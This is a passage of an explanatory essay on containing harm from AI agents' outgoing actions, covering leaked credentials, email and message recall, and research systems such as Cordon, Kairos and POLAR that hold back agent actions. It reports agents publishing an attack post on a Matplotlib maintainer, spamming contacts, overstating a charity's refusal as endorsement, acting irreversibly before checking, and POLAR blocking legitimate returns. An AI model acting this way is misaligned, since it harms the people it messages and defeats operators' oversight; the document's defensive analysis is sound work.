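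Many leaks never reach this system, such as keys in npm packages and passwords that the scanner doesn't recognise. A password for a company's own database has no outside issuer to revoke it. GitHub's *About validity checks* describes a feature that tests a discovered key with its issuer so that owners can deal with working keys first, but this too requires an issuer. GitGuardian found that 46% of the critical secrets in its customers' systems had no such test, so a team that acts only on confirmed keys would leave those in place.

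### Short-lived credentials

A credential that expires quickly becomes useless even if nobody notices that it leaked. Each time a program starts work, it proves its identity to a central service and receives a credential that lasts 15 minutes or an hour, so it doesn't need to keep a permanent key in a file. eSecurity Planet's *Thousands of Leaked AWS Access Keys Are Still Active* argues that short-lived credentials matter more as companies give AI agents their own identities, since every permanent key an agent holds is another that could leak.

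If an agent posts a credential with one hour left on a site where the median time to first misuse is 3 days, the formula gives about a 1% chance that somebody misuses it before it expires. A permanent key posted there would have a 50% chance of being misused within three days and would almost certainly be misused within a month. On GitHub, where the median is 2 minutes, an hour is far too long to prevent misuse, though expiry still limits how long the misuse can go on. Even 15 minutes, the shortest lifetime AWS allows, is too long to stop the fastest attackers there from using the credential.

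Clutch Security (2024) argues from its decoy test that owners should not rely on rotation, because attackers can use a leaked key before its owner replaces it, in some cases in under a minute. The company, which sells products in this field, recommends short-lived identities instead. Replacing a key also achieves little if the leak continues. An agent with a bad saved instruction could publish each new key, as the software vendor's agents did with screenshots. But among the working leaked keys whose age Truffle Security could check, half were more than five years old and fewer than 1% were less than a month old, so making keys expire after an hour would have made nearly all of them harmless.

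Short lifetimes move part of the risk to the service that issues the credentials. An attacker who controls the agent, for example by giving it malicious instructions, can have it request a new credential whenever the old one expires. The company then has to block the agent's identity, which brings back the problem of active sessions. An intruder who creates a new user account before the credential expires keeps that account afterward.

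Some services don't support this approach because they offer only permanent keys. A company can try to imitate short-lived keys by creating and deleting permanent ones, but this depends on how quickly deletion takes effect. Leon points out that with Google's older API keys, the company would have to wait 23 minutes after deleting each key before it could rely on the key no longer working. A key created for a two-minute agent task would therefore be usable for about 25 minutes.

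Limiting what a credential allows helps in cases where revoking it quickly doesn't. A key that can only read one table of invoices can't create users or start computers, so after revoking it, its owner doesn't have to search for hidden accounts and already knows which customers to warn. But these limits take work to set for each task, and an agent with too few permissions will stop and ask for more, so busy developers often give it a key with full access.

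## Messages sent by agents and the limits of recall

In January 2026, Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, began using the open-source agent OpenClaw to send himself a daily news digest. He then gave it access to iMessage. *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents*, a Bloomberg story reprinted in The Star, reports that the agent sent more than 500 messages to Boyd and his wife, and others to seemingly random contacts.

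Boyd's account doesn't explain what triggered the agent. He concluded that the software was dangerous and wrote his own security patches. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, replied that OpenClaw was unfinished and meant for technically skilled people who understand the risks. That defence is weak here, since Boyd is a software engineer and presumably the kind of user Steinberger had in mind.

Boyd's messages may have contained nothing confidential. A leaked file does harm through its contents, but an unwanted message can also do harm by arriving, making a false claim or appearing to come from someone who didn't write it. In those cases, telling the recipients what happened may matter more than removing the copies. A message can also lead to a leak. Kasimir Schulz of the security company HiddenLayer points out that OpenClaw can read private data, communicate with outsiders and take in text from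 strangers, so a stranger's text could lead it to send private data out.

### The post about a Matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, closed the pull request because Matplotlib requires a person who understands each change and he had written up this task for beginners to practise on. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written that accused Shambaugh of prejudice, as the programmer Simon Willison describes in *12th February 2026* (Willison, 2026). The post was about 1,100 words long and attributed his decision to ego and fear of competition.

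In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on the case, Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's activity from public GitHub records. The agent worked day and night for 59 hours, publishing the attack eight hours in and apologizing later in the same stretch. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* quotes the agent as "de-escalating and apologizing" and promising to read projects' policies before contributing.

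The blog post with the attack stayed online after the apology. Deleting it might not have removed the text from the history of the GitHub repository that held the blog, and people who followed the discussion had probably already received the link by email.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and said that nobody had reviewed the post before it went up. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". Shambaugh, who has no logs from the operator's computer, estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article* found no way to tell which was true from the information then online. The uncertainty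 affects who deserves the blame, but Shambaugh had the same remedies in each case.

### The AI Village emails

In AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, several agents, each with a computer and an email account, pursue a shared goal in public. For the week of Christmas 2025, the goal was to do random acts of kindness and get confirmation that people appreciated them. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own page on the week, reports that the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails. A language model wrote the page's summary, which carries a notice that it may contain mistakes.

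The best-documented email went to Rob Pike, one of the creators of the Go programming language, who responded furiously. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed its history from the project's public records. At 18:37 UTC on Christmas Day, the agent reported that it had typed Pike's address into Gmail. It added the subject and text in later sessions and reported sending the message at 18:43. The email was therefore an unsent draft for about six minutes, during which anyone watching could have stopped it.

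For each email, the agents checked that Gmail displayed its "Message sent" notice and that the number of messages in the sent folder had gone up by one. They treated the notice as proof that the task was complete, although it also contained the Undo button, their last chance to cancel the email.

Dan Abramov, a well-known programmer, wrote back that spamming people is not a kindness and asked for confirmation that the agents had discussed the matter. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied "Stop." The project's team then told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first. Adam Binksmith, the project's co-creator, replied to Willison that the team should probably have given that instruction earlier, when the agents were writing to charities.

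In that earlier episode, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks to charities and games journalists. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how the emails became less accurate over time. The agents had built a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits, and the charity Heifer International had declined to use it. One agent presented the refusal to the others as a kind of endorsement, and after dozens of emails the agents were claiming that Heifer had validated the tool and was using it worldwide. Only a few dozen of the emails reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. Willison's article quotes the project as saying that the agents "sent" about 300 emails, but the project has since changed the wording to "attempted to send".

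Willison objects less to the mistakes than to the agents sending unsolicited email without human review. He also notes that taking away their email accounts might not have been enough, because an agent with unrestricted use of a computer can open a free account elsewhere.

Strangers' agents still send such emails. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) reprints two that Schneier, a security expert, had received that month. The sender of one claimed to be an autonomous Claude model with $4.75 in a digital wallet and 24 hours to turn it into $10. A recipient can't check such a claim and may not know whom to ask to make the messages stop.

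### How an email leaves the sender's control

Mail servers pass messages to one another under the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). The standard, *RFC 5321* (Klensin, 2008), gives an example in which Smith writes to Jones, Green and Brown at another company. Smith's server connects to the company's server and gives the sender's address, then each recipient's. The company's server accepts Jones and Brown but rejects Green, who has no mailbox there. Smith's server then sends the text once, and the company's server makes the copies for Jones and Brown.

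When the receiving server has the whole text, it replies with the code 250, which makes it responsible for delivering the message or reporting that it could not. Until the transfer is complete, Smith's server can break the connection, and the receiving server must then discard what it has. After the 250, the standard has no command for recalling the message.

In Gray's terms, the reply turns the email into a real action. Until then, the operator can still delete it from the sending server. The email usually waits there for only a few seconds, but if the receiving server is down, the sending server queues it and retries, often for several days. An administrator who notices the mistake in that time can remove the email from the queue before it leaves.

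An email to people at five companies involves at least five transfers, so four companies may already have it while the fifth transfer is pending. An address can also be a mailing list with thousands of members, and the sender may not know how many copies that single transfer produced.

The invented addresses in the AI Village case probably did little harm, but a message that comes back as undeliverable may not have stayed private. If the receiving server rejects an address when the sending server first gives it, the text never leaves the sender. Klensin notes that some servers check addresses only after they have received the text. Those servers receive a copy even of the messages they reject.

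Under the standard, a receiving server may refuse mail for any operational or technical reason that makes sense to the people who run it. They also decide what happens to the mail it accepts, and may scan it, copy it to an archive or forward it to another address.

### Undo, recall and delete

Mail and chat programs offer several features for getting a message back, which work in quite different ways.

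| Feature | What it does | When it works | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail's Undo Send | Delays sending | For 5 to 30 seconds | Nothing, if the user acts in time |
| Outlook.com's undo prompt | Delays sending | For a time the user sets | Nothing, if the user acts in time |
| Microsoft 365 recall within an organisation | Removes the email from mailboxes | For up to a year by default | Copies outside Microsoft's online mailboxes |
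| Microsoft 365 recall between organisations | Removes the email from mailboxes | If the receiving organisation has approved the sender's | Copies at all other organisations and providers |
| Slack deletion | Removes the message from Slack's servers | If the workspace's settings allow it | Emailed notifications and exported records |
| WhatsApp's "Delete for everyone" | Tells recipients' devices to remove the message | For about two days | Photos that a phone has already saved |
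| iMessage's Undo Send | Tells recipients' devices to remove the message | For two minutes | Messages on devices with older software |

Gmail's Undo Send feature holds each email for a period the user has chosen, up to 30 seconds. Pressing Undo in that time cancels the email before any outside copy exists, but somebody has to notice the mistake before the period ends. The delay is part of Gmail's own website and apps, so emails that a program sends another way may not be delayed.

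Microsoft's feature recalls emails that have already been delivered. The older version depended on the Outlook program on the recipient's computer, and Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* puts its average success rate at only about 50%. Since 2023, Microsoft's servers have removed the email directly from the mailboxes. They can do this even after the recipient has read it, unless an administrator has turned that option off. Practical 365's *Follow Up Improvements for the “New” Message Recall* lists the default settings, which allow recall for 365 days and do not alert the recipients. A colleague may therefore act on an email and later be unable to find it.

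Microsoft's cloud-based message recall originally worked only within an organisation. Microsoft gave privacy and legal reasons for not recalling emails sent to outside recipients. A customer may need an email as evidence of what a company promised, and the company shouldn't be able to remove it from the customer's mailbox. Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall* adds that recall doesn't reach mailboxes on a company's own servers either, even within one organisation.

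Microsoft has since announced recall between organisations. AdminDroid, which makes management software for Microsoft 365, gave mid-August 2026 as the start of the rollout. Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* states that the feature is off by default. The receiving organisation has to turn it on and list the organisations that may use it. ChangePilot's *Exchange Online Cross-Tenant Recall* notes that it doesn't cover Gmail or other providers. A company can therefore agree in advance to let a partner recall mistaken emails, so that they don't remain as outside copies. This could work well between a manufacturer and its regular suppliers, but it will hardly help with emails to strangers, who have no reason to approve the sender.

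Slack stores messages on its own servers, and everyone in a channel reads the same copy, so deleting a message removes it for all of them. Administrators decide whether users may delete their own messages, and on some plans they can keep a record of deleted ones.

WhatsApp and iMessage encrypt messages so that only the people in the conversation can read them, and the readable copies are on their devices. To delete a message for everyone, the sender's phone in effect sends a second message instructing the other phones to remove the first. Deletion fails if a phone's software is too old to support the instruction, and WhatsApp warns that it won't notify the sender of the failure. In both services, a notice remains in the conversation showing recipients that the sender withdrew a message.

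Boyd would have had to withdraw more than 500 messages one by one, each within two minutes after it was sent. He could not have withdrawn any that went out as ordinary texts, as happens when a contact doesn't use iMessage.

### What recipients have already kept

Phones usually show the start of a message on the lock screen. A recipient can read this preview without opening the message, so the sender may not be able to tell that it was read. Android phones can also keep a list of the past day's notifications, which may include messages the sender has since deleted.

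Forwarding an email creates a new message with its own copy of the text, so recalling the original may not remove a forwarded copy from a mailbox elsewhere. A recall also can't remove attachments saved to a laptop. Companies in regulated industries often have to archive their correspondence, and an archive would be of little use to a regulator if senders could remove emails from it.

Programs also read messages as they arrive. A sales system may copy the sender's details and the text into a customer's record. A recipient's own agent may have summarised the email, put a date in the calendar or sent an answer. A recall won't reverse these separate actions, or what people did after reading the message. For example, deleting the post by Meta's agent would not have closed the access that an employee had opened by following its advice.

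### Asking many recipients to delete a message

Where no recall feature applies, the sender can write to the recipients and ask them to delete the message. Suppose each of *n* recipients does so with probability *p*, and that their decisions are independent. The chance that every copy goes is then

p^n

If each recipient independently has a 98% chance of complying with a deletion request, the chance that all of them comply is 82% for 10 recipients, 50% for 34 and 2% for 200. With 200 recipients, an average of four copies remain. For a 90% chance of removing all 200 copies, each recipient would need to be 99.95% likely to comply, or about one failure in 1,900 requests.

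The assumption of independence is often wrong. If the 200 recipients work at ten companies, 20 at each, and an administrator at each company deletes all the copies there, then only ten decisions matter and the chance of complete removal returns to 82%. The average number of copies left is still four, but usually none remain, and 20 remain when one company fails to act.

Recall reduces the number of people the sender has to ask to delete the message. If 150 of the 200 recipients work for the sender's own organisation and recall removes all their copies, 50 requests remain and the chance that everyone complies rises from 2% to 36%. Forwarding adds a recipient the sender doesn't know about and so can't ask.

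The figure of 98% is an assumption, and it looks generous for strangers. The AI Village agents mostly got no reply to their emails, and a request to delete a message may also go unread. European law obliges some recipients to erase personal data on request, but the sender usually can't check whether they have, and a recipient who confirms deletion may still have copies in backups.

The harm a remaining copy can do depends on the message. A leftover copy of a clumsy thank-you email harms nobody, so the AI Village team didn't need to ask Pike to delete his. If the message is a list of people in danger, a single copy may be enough to harm them if the wrong person has it.

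### Corrections and apologies

Compensating actions are easier for messages than for public posts, because the sender normally has a list of the recipients. An operator whose agent told a few dozen charities that Heifer International had adopted its tool can write to the same addresses and say that the charity hadn't. The correction fixes the false belief of everyone who reads it, but it doesn't reach anyone to whom a recipient repeated the claim, and it takes up more of the recipients' time. Tekofsky's post mentions no such correction, only the new instruction to the agents.

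A public attack is harder to correct because nobody knows who has read it. Shambaugh began drafting his own account on the day of the attack, and he reports that it has worked "for now". He was unusually well prepared, since he recognised the author as an agent, understood the software and had hours to spare for writing. Even so, he wrote in an earlier post that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally where people had linked directly to its blog. Readers who had started from his account or the full GitHub discussion were more likely to side with him. A quarter is a rough guide to opinion, because only people who care enough write comments, but the pattern suggests that a correction works best when it appears alongside the original.

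The technology site Ars Technica then published an article about the case that quoted sentences Shambaugh had never written. His website blocks AI programs from reading it, and he guesses that a chatbot that couldn't open the page made up plausible quotations instead. If so, the block kept a journalist's chatbot from reading his correction, while the attack remained open to anyone. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that AI had generated the quotations, and its reporter apologised.

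Some readers took the withdrawal to mean that the story itself was false. Shambaugh asked the site to restore the text and state exactly what was wrong with it. He also asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, so that the public could still see what had happened. Although he had the most reason to want the attack gone, he preferred to keep the evidence because a correction is hard to understand without the original.

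An apology can repair a relationship if the recipient believes that the behaviour will change, but the agent's apology gave little reason to believe that. According to its configuration file, it starts each session fresh, so its promise to read the rules would last only if the agent saved it. The agent continued to submit code to other projects. The operator could have changed its instructions or switched it off, but left it running for six days after the attack and offered what Shambaugh calls a half-hearted apology. Binksmith's response was more useful to the people who had complained about AI Village, because he admitted the delay and changed the agents' instructions the next day. Abramov had asked for much the same thing. He wanted the emails to stop and didn't ask anyone to retrieve the one he had received.

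### Returning privileged documents

American courts have a procedure for privileged documents accidentally sent to the other side in a lawsuit. A lawyer's confidential advice to a client is privileged, meaning that the other side can't demand to see it. A client who discloses the advice can lose, or "waive", this protection. Lawsuits can involve millions of emails, and somebody will sometimes hand over a privileged one by mistake.

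Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b), in force since 2008, a disclosure in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency does not waive the privilege if it was inadvertent and the holder of the privilege took reasonable steps to prevent it and acted promptly to correct it. A related rule of civil procedure covers documents that a party produces in a lawsuit. Once notified of the mistake, the other side must promptly return, set aside or destroy the document and any copies, and must not use it until a court has settled any dispute over the privilege claim. If it has already passed the document on, it must take reasonable steps to get it back.

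Suppose a company's agent is collecting documents for a lawsuit and sends the other side a memo in which the company's lawyer describes the weakest part of its case. If the company meets the rule's conditions, the other side can't use the memo as evidence. That restores the company's legal position, which is often the main thing at stake, but the other side's lawyers may still remember which part of the case the memo called weak and prepare their questions accordingly.

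Whether a company that relied on an agent had taken reasonable steps would depend on the facts. Under the explanatory note to the rule, screening documents with advanced software may count as a reasonable step, so using a program isn't careless in itself. A company that let an agent send documents without any screening would find it harder to show that its steps were reasonable.

The rule also covers only disclosures made in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency, so it wouldn't cover the same memo if the agent had emailed it to a newspaper. Many companies end their emails with a notice telling unintended recipients to delete them, but the notice alone rarely binds someone who never agreed to it.

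### The Afghan applicants' data

In February 2022, a human official in British defence sent a far more dangerous message. Afghans who had worked with British forces had applied to move to the United Kingdom after the Taliban took power in 2021. While trying to verify some of the applications, the official emailed a spreadsheet outside the government's authorised systems. Defence Secretary John Healey told the House of Commons in July 2025 that the official believed the file held 150 applicants' names. It held information on 18,714 applicants, including contact details and in some cases details of relatives.

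The ministry learned of the leak in August 2023, when part of the data appeared on Facebook. By then the spreadsheet had been outside its control for 18 months. Recalling the original email would have achieved nothing, and the ministry had no list of who had the file. In September 2023, the High Court banned the press from reporting the leak or the ban itself. The ban may have slowed the data's spread by keeping people from looking for it, but it also meant that most of the people in the spreadsheet didn't know they had a reason to take precautions until the court lifted it in July 2025.

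The ministry's main remedy was a secret scheme to bring the applicants it considered most at risk to Britain. Healey reported that 900 of them and 3,600 family members had arrived or were on their way, at a cost of about £400 million, or roughly £89,000 per person.

An earlier mistake by the same ministry was easier to remedy. In September 2021, it sent an email to 245 Afghans who were eligible for evacuation, with all their addresses visible to every recipient. Two people replied to the whole list, and one reply included the sender's location. The ministry asked the recipients to delete the email, but if each had an independent 98% chance of doing so, the chance that all 245 did would be under 1%. It also asked them to change their email addresses and send it the new ones through a secure form. Like a password, an email address can be replaced, which makes leaked copies less useful. The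 applicants on the 2022 spreadsheet could change their phone numbers, but not their names or the fact that they had applied.

Officials also had to judge how dangerous the 2022 leak was without knowing who had the file. Paul Rimmer, a former senior defence intelligence official, reviewed the question for the government in 2025 and concluded that appearing on the spreadsheet was unlikely by itself to make someone a target, partly because the Taliban had inherited a lot of other information from the previous Afghan government. The government then closed the secret scheme to new applicants but honoured invitations it had already issued.

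## Holding back an action before it leaves the operator's systems

In the billing example, the customer names became public when the agent's software posted the change to GitHub. Until then, the operator had complete control over them. Several research groups have built software that intervenes just before this point. The agent works on a private copy of the files, so the operator can discard its changes. The software holds anything outgoing, such as an email, post or upload, in a queue until it passes a check.

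Holding back an agent's action applies Gray's rule of deferring real actions. The check before release is harder than in crash recovery, where the system only needs to be able to restore its own state to solve the output commit problem. An agent's operator also needs to know whether the message should be sent.

### Cordon, from tool call to release

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats everything an agent does for one task as a single transaction. In its example, an agent investigating a service failure reads the service's logs, which happen to contain an API key. It summarises the logs, writes a note on how to fix the fault, and prepares a Slack message to the engineers on duty. Each step looks reasonable by itself, and a check of the Slack message alone may not detect that its text comes from a file containing a key.

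When the model writes a tool call, Cordon intercepts it before the tool runs and attaches it to the current task. Reading the logs changes nothing, so that call runs at once, but Cordon labels the result and records its origin. When the agent summarises the logs, Cordon records that the summary depends on them. These records form a graph that links each thing the agent read to whatever it later made from it. Cordon builds this graph from the operations, so the graph doesn't depend on the model's account of what it did.

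Next, the agent writes its note, and Cordon saves it in "shadow state", a separate version of the project that includes the agent's changes. The agent sees its work there, while the real project stays unchanged. If the agent runs a command, Cordon runs it in a temporary copy of the folder, with the network blocked by default, and then checks which files the command changed.

The Slack message goes into a queue called the effect outbox. Each entry records the destination, the content, where the content came from, whether anyone has authorised it, and a unique identifier.

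Cordon then checks the whole task against a set of rules. One rule forbids any path in the graph from a secret to a destination that isn't authorised to receive it. Under another, material from untrusted sources can't justify a change to a sensitive file. Any human approval covers one action, one destination and one period of time. In the example, the graph links the logs to the summary and the summary to the message, so Cordon can hold the message even if the key no longer appears in the text.

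If the check passes, Cordon writes a list of everything it is about to do, so that it can recover from a crash, then moves the file changes into the real project and releases the messages. If the check fails, it discards the changes and cancels the messages. Once a message has been sent, Cordon can only record what happened and help with compensation, as in a saga. After a crash, it doesn't resend a message unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed, which avoids the duplicate payments that Ding and colleagues describe.

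These guarantees cover only tools that work through Cordon and describe their effects. Cordon rejects other tools or records that it could not control them.

### How Cordon performed

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows, one for each combination of nine types of existing defence and five types of risk. Without protection, an agent using the DeepSeek-V4-Pro model carried out the forbidden action in all 45. The researchers' versions of existing defences, such as sandboxes and filters on outgoing text, stopped the action in 14 workflows, detected it too late in 5 and missed it in 26. Cordon stopped it in all 45.

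The researchers designed the workflows around the risks that Cordon tracks, so a perfect score is weak evidence of how well it handles other risks. Only 18 of the 45 workflows, in two of the five types, involve secrets leaving the system. The others involve harmful file changes or mass deletions, which an operator can often undo by restoring a backup.

Cordon did not measurably reduce the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks. The agent completed 90.0% of a set of customer-service tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and all of a set of command-line tasks either way.

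The delay depended mostly on approvals. The 45 risky workflows took an average of 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds with it when the approver accepted everything, including about 12 seconds spent waiting for approval. When the approver refused everything, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because the agent stopped sooner. In these tests, preset policies accepted or refused the actions, and a person in a meeting would take much longer to respond. The approval counts cover only risky workflows, so they don't show how often Cordon would interrupt ordinary work.

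### Kairos and the decision to wait

Cordon depends on the agent's software to pass on its tool calls. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the check at the edge of the machine. The agent runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose connections to the outside pass through a monitor. Tool calls, typed commands and scripts written by the agent all reach the monitor as the same kinds of file changes and network requests, so Kairos works with commercial agents whose code the operator can't see or change.

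With Kairos, the operator writes a short policy that lists trusted sources, sensitive data and the destinations allowed to receive that data. Kairos releases an action if the values that control it, such as a recipient's address, come from a trusted source and the destination is allowed to receive the data. It refuses actions that a rule forbids and defers everything else. For example, it immediately sends a harmless request to an address from the user's instructions, but holds the same request if the address came from an incoming email.

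The agent continues working while an action waits. Kairos keeps deferred file changes in a separate layer and gives the agent a stand-in reply to a deferred request. The delay can produce evidence about whether the action is harmful. In one example, the agent follows an online guide and installs a script that runs whenever somebody commits code. Such scripts are common, so refusing them all would disrupt ordinary work. Kairos instead holds the script back from the real project. At the next commit, the script runs and tries to send out the user's private key. The policy blocks this request, and a reviewer then uses the record of the attempt to reject the script as well. The reviewer can be a person, but in the tests it was a second language model.

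Some requests can't wait in this way. If the agent needs the contents of a web page to continue, the reviewer has to decide before the request goes out.

Hempel and colleagues used three benchmarks in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, Kairos reduced the success rate of attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of its ordinary tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without it. When the researchers made Kairos refuse every action it would have deferred, the agent completed only 42.7% of its tasks, about half as many, and attacks succeeded about as often as with the reviewer.

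Kairos reduced task completion more on AgentDyn, whose tasks are more open-ended. Under attack, the agent completed 37.1% of tasks with Kairos, compared with 55.5% without it. Tasks with one held action succeeded at 90% of their usual rate, and tasks with two or more at 62%, because later steps often depended on the held actions. Kairos also increased the text that the models processed by 17.7% in ordinary AgentDojo runs. The mechanism itself added about two milliseconds to each file operation.

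The researchers ran each configuration once, on simulated tools. The benchmarks measure deliberate attacks, whereas the PixelLeak agents published screenshots without any attacker. Kairos would probably have held those uploads, since the agents chose the public repositories themselves. The reviewer would then have had to decide whether a developer who asked for pictures also wanted them public, and could have made the same mistake as the agent. Kairos also treats the connection to the model provider as internal, so it wouldn't stop an agent from sending the provider a configuration file full of keys.

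### POLAR and actions that nobody can reverse

Cordon and Kairos check whether an action is allowed. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, instead estimate whether anyone could undo it. For each tool, a human expert writes down in advance which other tool reverses its effect and how completely. An exact reversal scores up to 1. A reversal with some loss, such as cancelling a booking for a fee, scores less, and an external side effect scores 0. The score of a sequence π of reversing steps u is that of its weakest step:

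φ(π) = min φ(u)

If two steps score 0.99 and 0.855, the sequence scores 0.855. POLAR allows the actions because this is above its threshold of 0.80. If the sequence also includes an email to a customer, the score drops to 0 and POLAR refuses.

The researchers tested six models as customer-service agents for a simulated airline, shop and telecoms company, and scored each pairing of model and company from 0 to 1 on completing tasks. POLAR improved the score in 8 of the 18 pairings. On the airline tasks, four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, but the two stronger ones scored lower with POLAR than without it. In the shop, GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had blocked its attempts to process returns 150 times and exchanges 103 times, although customers can have good reasons to ask for either.

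Kang and colleagues also ran the airline test with only the rules for exact reversals. The airline has no tools for exact reversals, so POLAR refused almost every change. The score still improved by 0.087, compared with 0.080 under the full rules, so the experiment gives no evidence that careful scoring works better than simply refusing. It also doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented, because nobody judged which of the 1,745 blocked actions would have been harmful.

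This scoring gives every email and public post the same result, so an agent under POLAR's strict policy could never send or publish one. The score could help operators decide which actions to hold in a queue, but not which of those to release.

### Why Parallax cannot roll back an email

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) separates the language model from the program that carries out its actions. The model can only propose an action. The program checks the proposal using fixed rules, then a trained classifier, then another language model, and finally a person if those checks don't settle it. Before the program overwrites or deletes a file, it saves a copy so the user can restore it.

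Fokou claims that nothing within the system's own control is irreversible, but concedes that this doesn't apply to sent emails, published messages or requests to other companies' services. The program can restore a file from a saved copy, but it can't delete an email from a recipient's mailbox. Fokou therefore recommends requiring a person's approval for irreversible external actions, and accepts that the agent can then work only as fast as people answer.

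To test the checks, Fokou fed 280 harmful actions straight into the second program, as though an attacker had full control of the model. The default settings blocked 277 of them and none of 50 legitimate actions. The strictest settings blocked all 280, but also 18 of the legitimate ones (36%). These results probably overstate how well the checks work, because Fokou first used the tests to find and close gaps in the rules. Even with no false alarms in 50 legitimate actions, the true rate could be as high as about 6%. The fixed rules took less than a millisecond, while the classifier and the second model each took about two seconds.

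### Whether agents hold back without a check

Outside checks would matter less if agents took more care before irreversible steps without being told to. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks to test whether agents recognise when they shouldn't act. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and refuse or ask a question in the other, which differs in a single detail, such as a missing instruction or a contradiction that appears only once work has begun. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%.

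The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 models scored below 50%. Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at holding back. Some agents acted first and objected afterwards. One agent, asked to cancel a flight and book a later one, cancelled the flight before it found that the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other, and then told the user. It should have checked those instructions before cancelling.

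About half of the benchmark's tasks ask only for information, so it isn't mainly about irreversible actions, and it doesn't compare them with reversible ones. To test whether irreversibility itself makes an agent more careful, a researcher would have to keep the request the same and change only whether the agent could undo the action. Still, the results show that an operator can't count on an agent to stop in time.

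### Why irreversibility is a reason to wait

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general argument for waiting in 1974, using the example of building on wild land. Someone who builds now can't get the wild land back if it turns out to be more valuable than expected, while someone who waits can still build after learning more. The expected profit from building now therefore has to be higher than it otherwise would, because building removes the chance to choose later. This holds even for a person who doesn't mind risk. Hempel and colleagues cite the argument in support of deferral, but only for cases where keeping the option open has no downside.

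Suppose that sending a message now is worth 1, and there is a 1% chance that it contains a leak costing 200. The expected value of sending it is

1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1

Now suppose that a check catches 80% of leaks, but the delay reduces the benefit to 0.9. A leak then gets through only 0.2% of the time, and the expected value is

0.9 − 0.01 × 0.2 × 200 = 0.5

The more precise figure is about 0.49, because the messages that the check stops bring no benefit. Not sending the message is worth 0, so checking is the best of the three choices.

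Waiting is useful only because the check adds information. A queue that holds every message and then releases it unread is worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, which is worse than sending at once. Gmail's delayed sending has the same weakness if nobody checks the email before the delay ends.

If p is the chance of a leak, sending now is worth 1 − 200p and checking first is worth 0.9 − 40p. The two are equal when p is 0.0625%. Below that, the delay loses more value than the check saves. Above 2.25%, sending has negative value even after a check, and the operator should hold the message until a better check is available.

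| Chance of a leak | Send now | Check first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.98 | 0.90 | Send now |
| 0.1% | 0.80 | 0.86 | Check first |
| 1% | −1.00 | 0.50 | Check first |
| 5% | −9.00 | −1.10 | Don't send |

The chance of a leak differs greatly between tasks. A meeting reminder may belong in the first row, while a message that an agent wrote after reading customer records may belong in the third or fourth. An operator who checks both in the same way will either waste time on the reminder or take too much risk with the records.

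False alarms also reduce the value of a check. Suppose Fokou's test results applied to this message. The default settings would be worth about 0.88. The strictest settings would let no leak through but would block 36% of legitimate messages, lowering the value to about 0.58. They would be better only if the harm from a leak were more than about 3,000 times the message's value. This could be true of a file like the list of Afghan applicants, but the ratio would be far lower for most business emails.

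### Approval without reading

People who receive many approval requests may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. The wide use of Claude Code's "don't ask again" option suggests that many users prefer not to be asked.

In the example, sending the message is better than not sending it only if the check catches at least 55% of leaks. A person who spots 80% of the leaks in the requests they read, but reads only half of the requests, catches 40% overall, and the expected value falls to −0.3. The operator may also feel safer than before because someone has formally approved every message.

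One response is to ask people to review fewer actions. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 messages, 10 of which contain a leak, and an automatic check flags 8 of those and 5% of the harmless ones. A person then reads about 58 messages instead of 1,000, and about one in seven contains a leak instead of one in 100. The reviewer has much more reason to pay attention, but the 2 leaks the check missed go out unread. Kairos shows that software can decide most cases, at least in simulations. In the ordinary AgentDojo runs, its policy released 83% of actions directly, and the second model approved all but one of the rest.

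Parallax limits how many approval requests it sends and treats a request as refused if no one answers within a set time, five minutes by default. Neither Parallax nor Cordon was tested with real approvers, so the evaluations don't show whether these measures keep people reading the requests.

### Lost speed

Queues also take away some of the speed that makes agents useful, but the loss is small when only the last step leaves the operator's systems. In the billing example, the agent can read the files, change the code and run the tests at full speed, and only the posting waits. A delay of a few seconds or even an hour rarely matters there, because the human reviewers may not look at the change until the afternoon.

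Holding back actions does more harm to tasks that depend on answers from outside, as the AgentDyn results show. An agent doing the job of Gray's travel agent would have to stop at each booking. If an approval takes all night, the short-lived credential that the action needs may also have expired, and the software has to request a new one before releasing the action.

An operator can reduce the delay by approving a narrow type of action in advance, such as messages to colleagues that contain no customer data.

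### Private material that a check does not recognise

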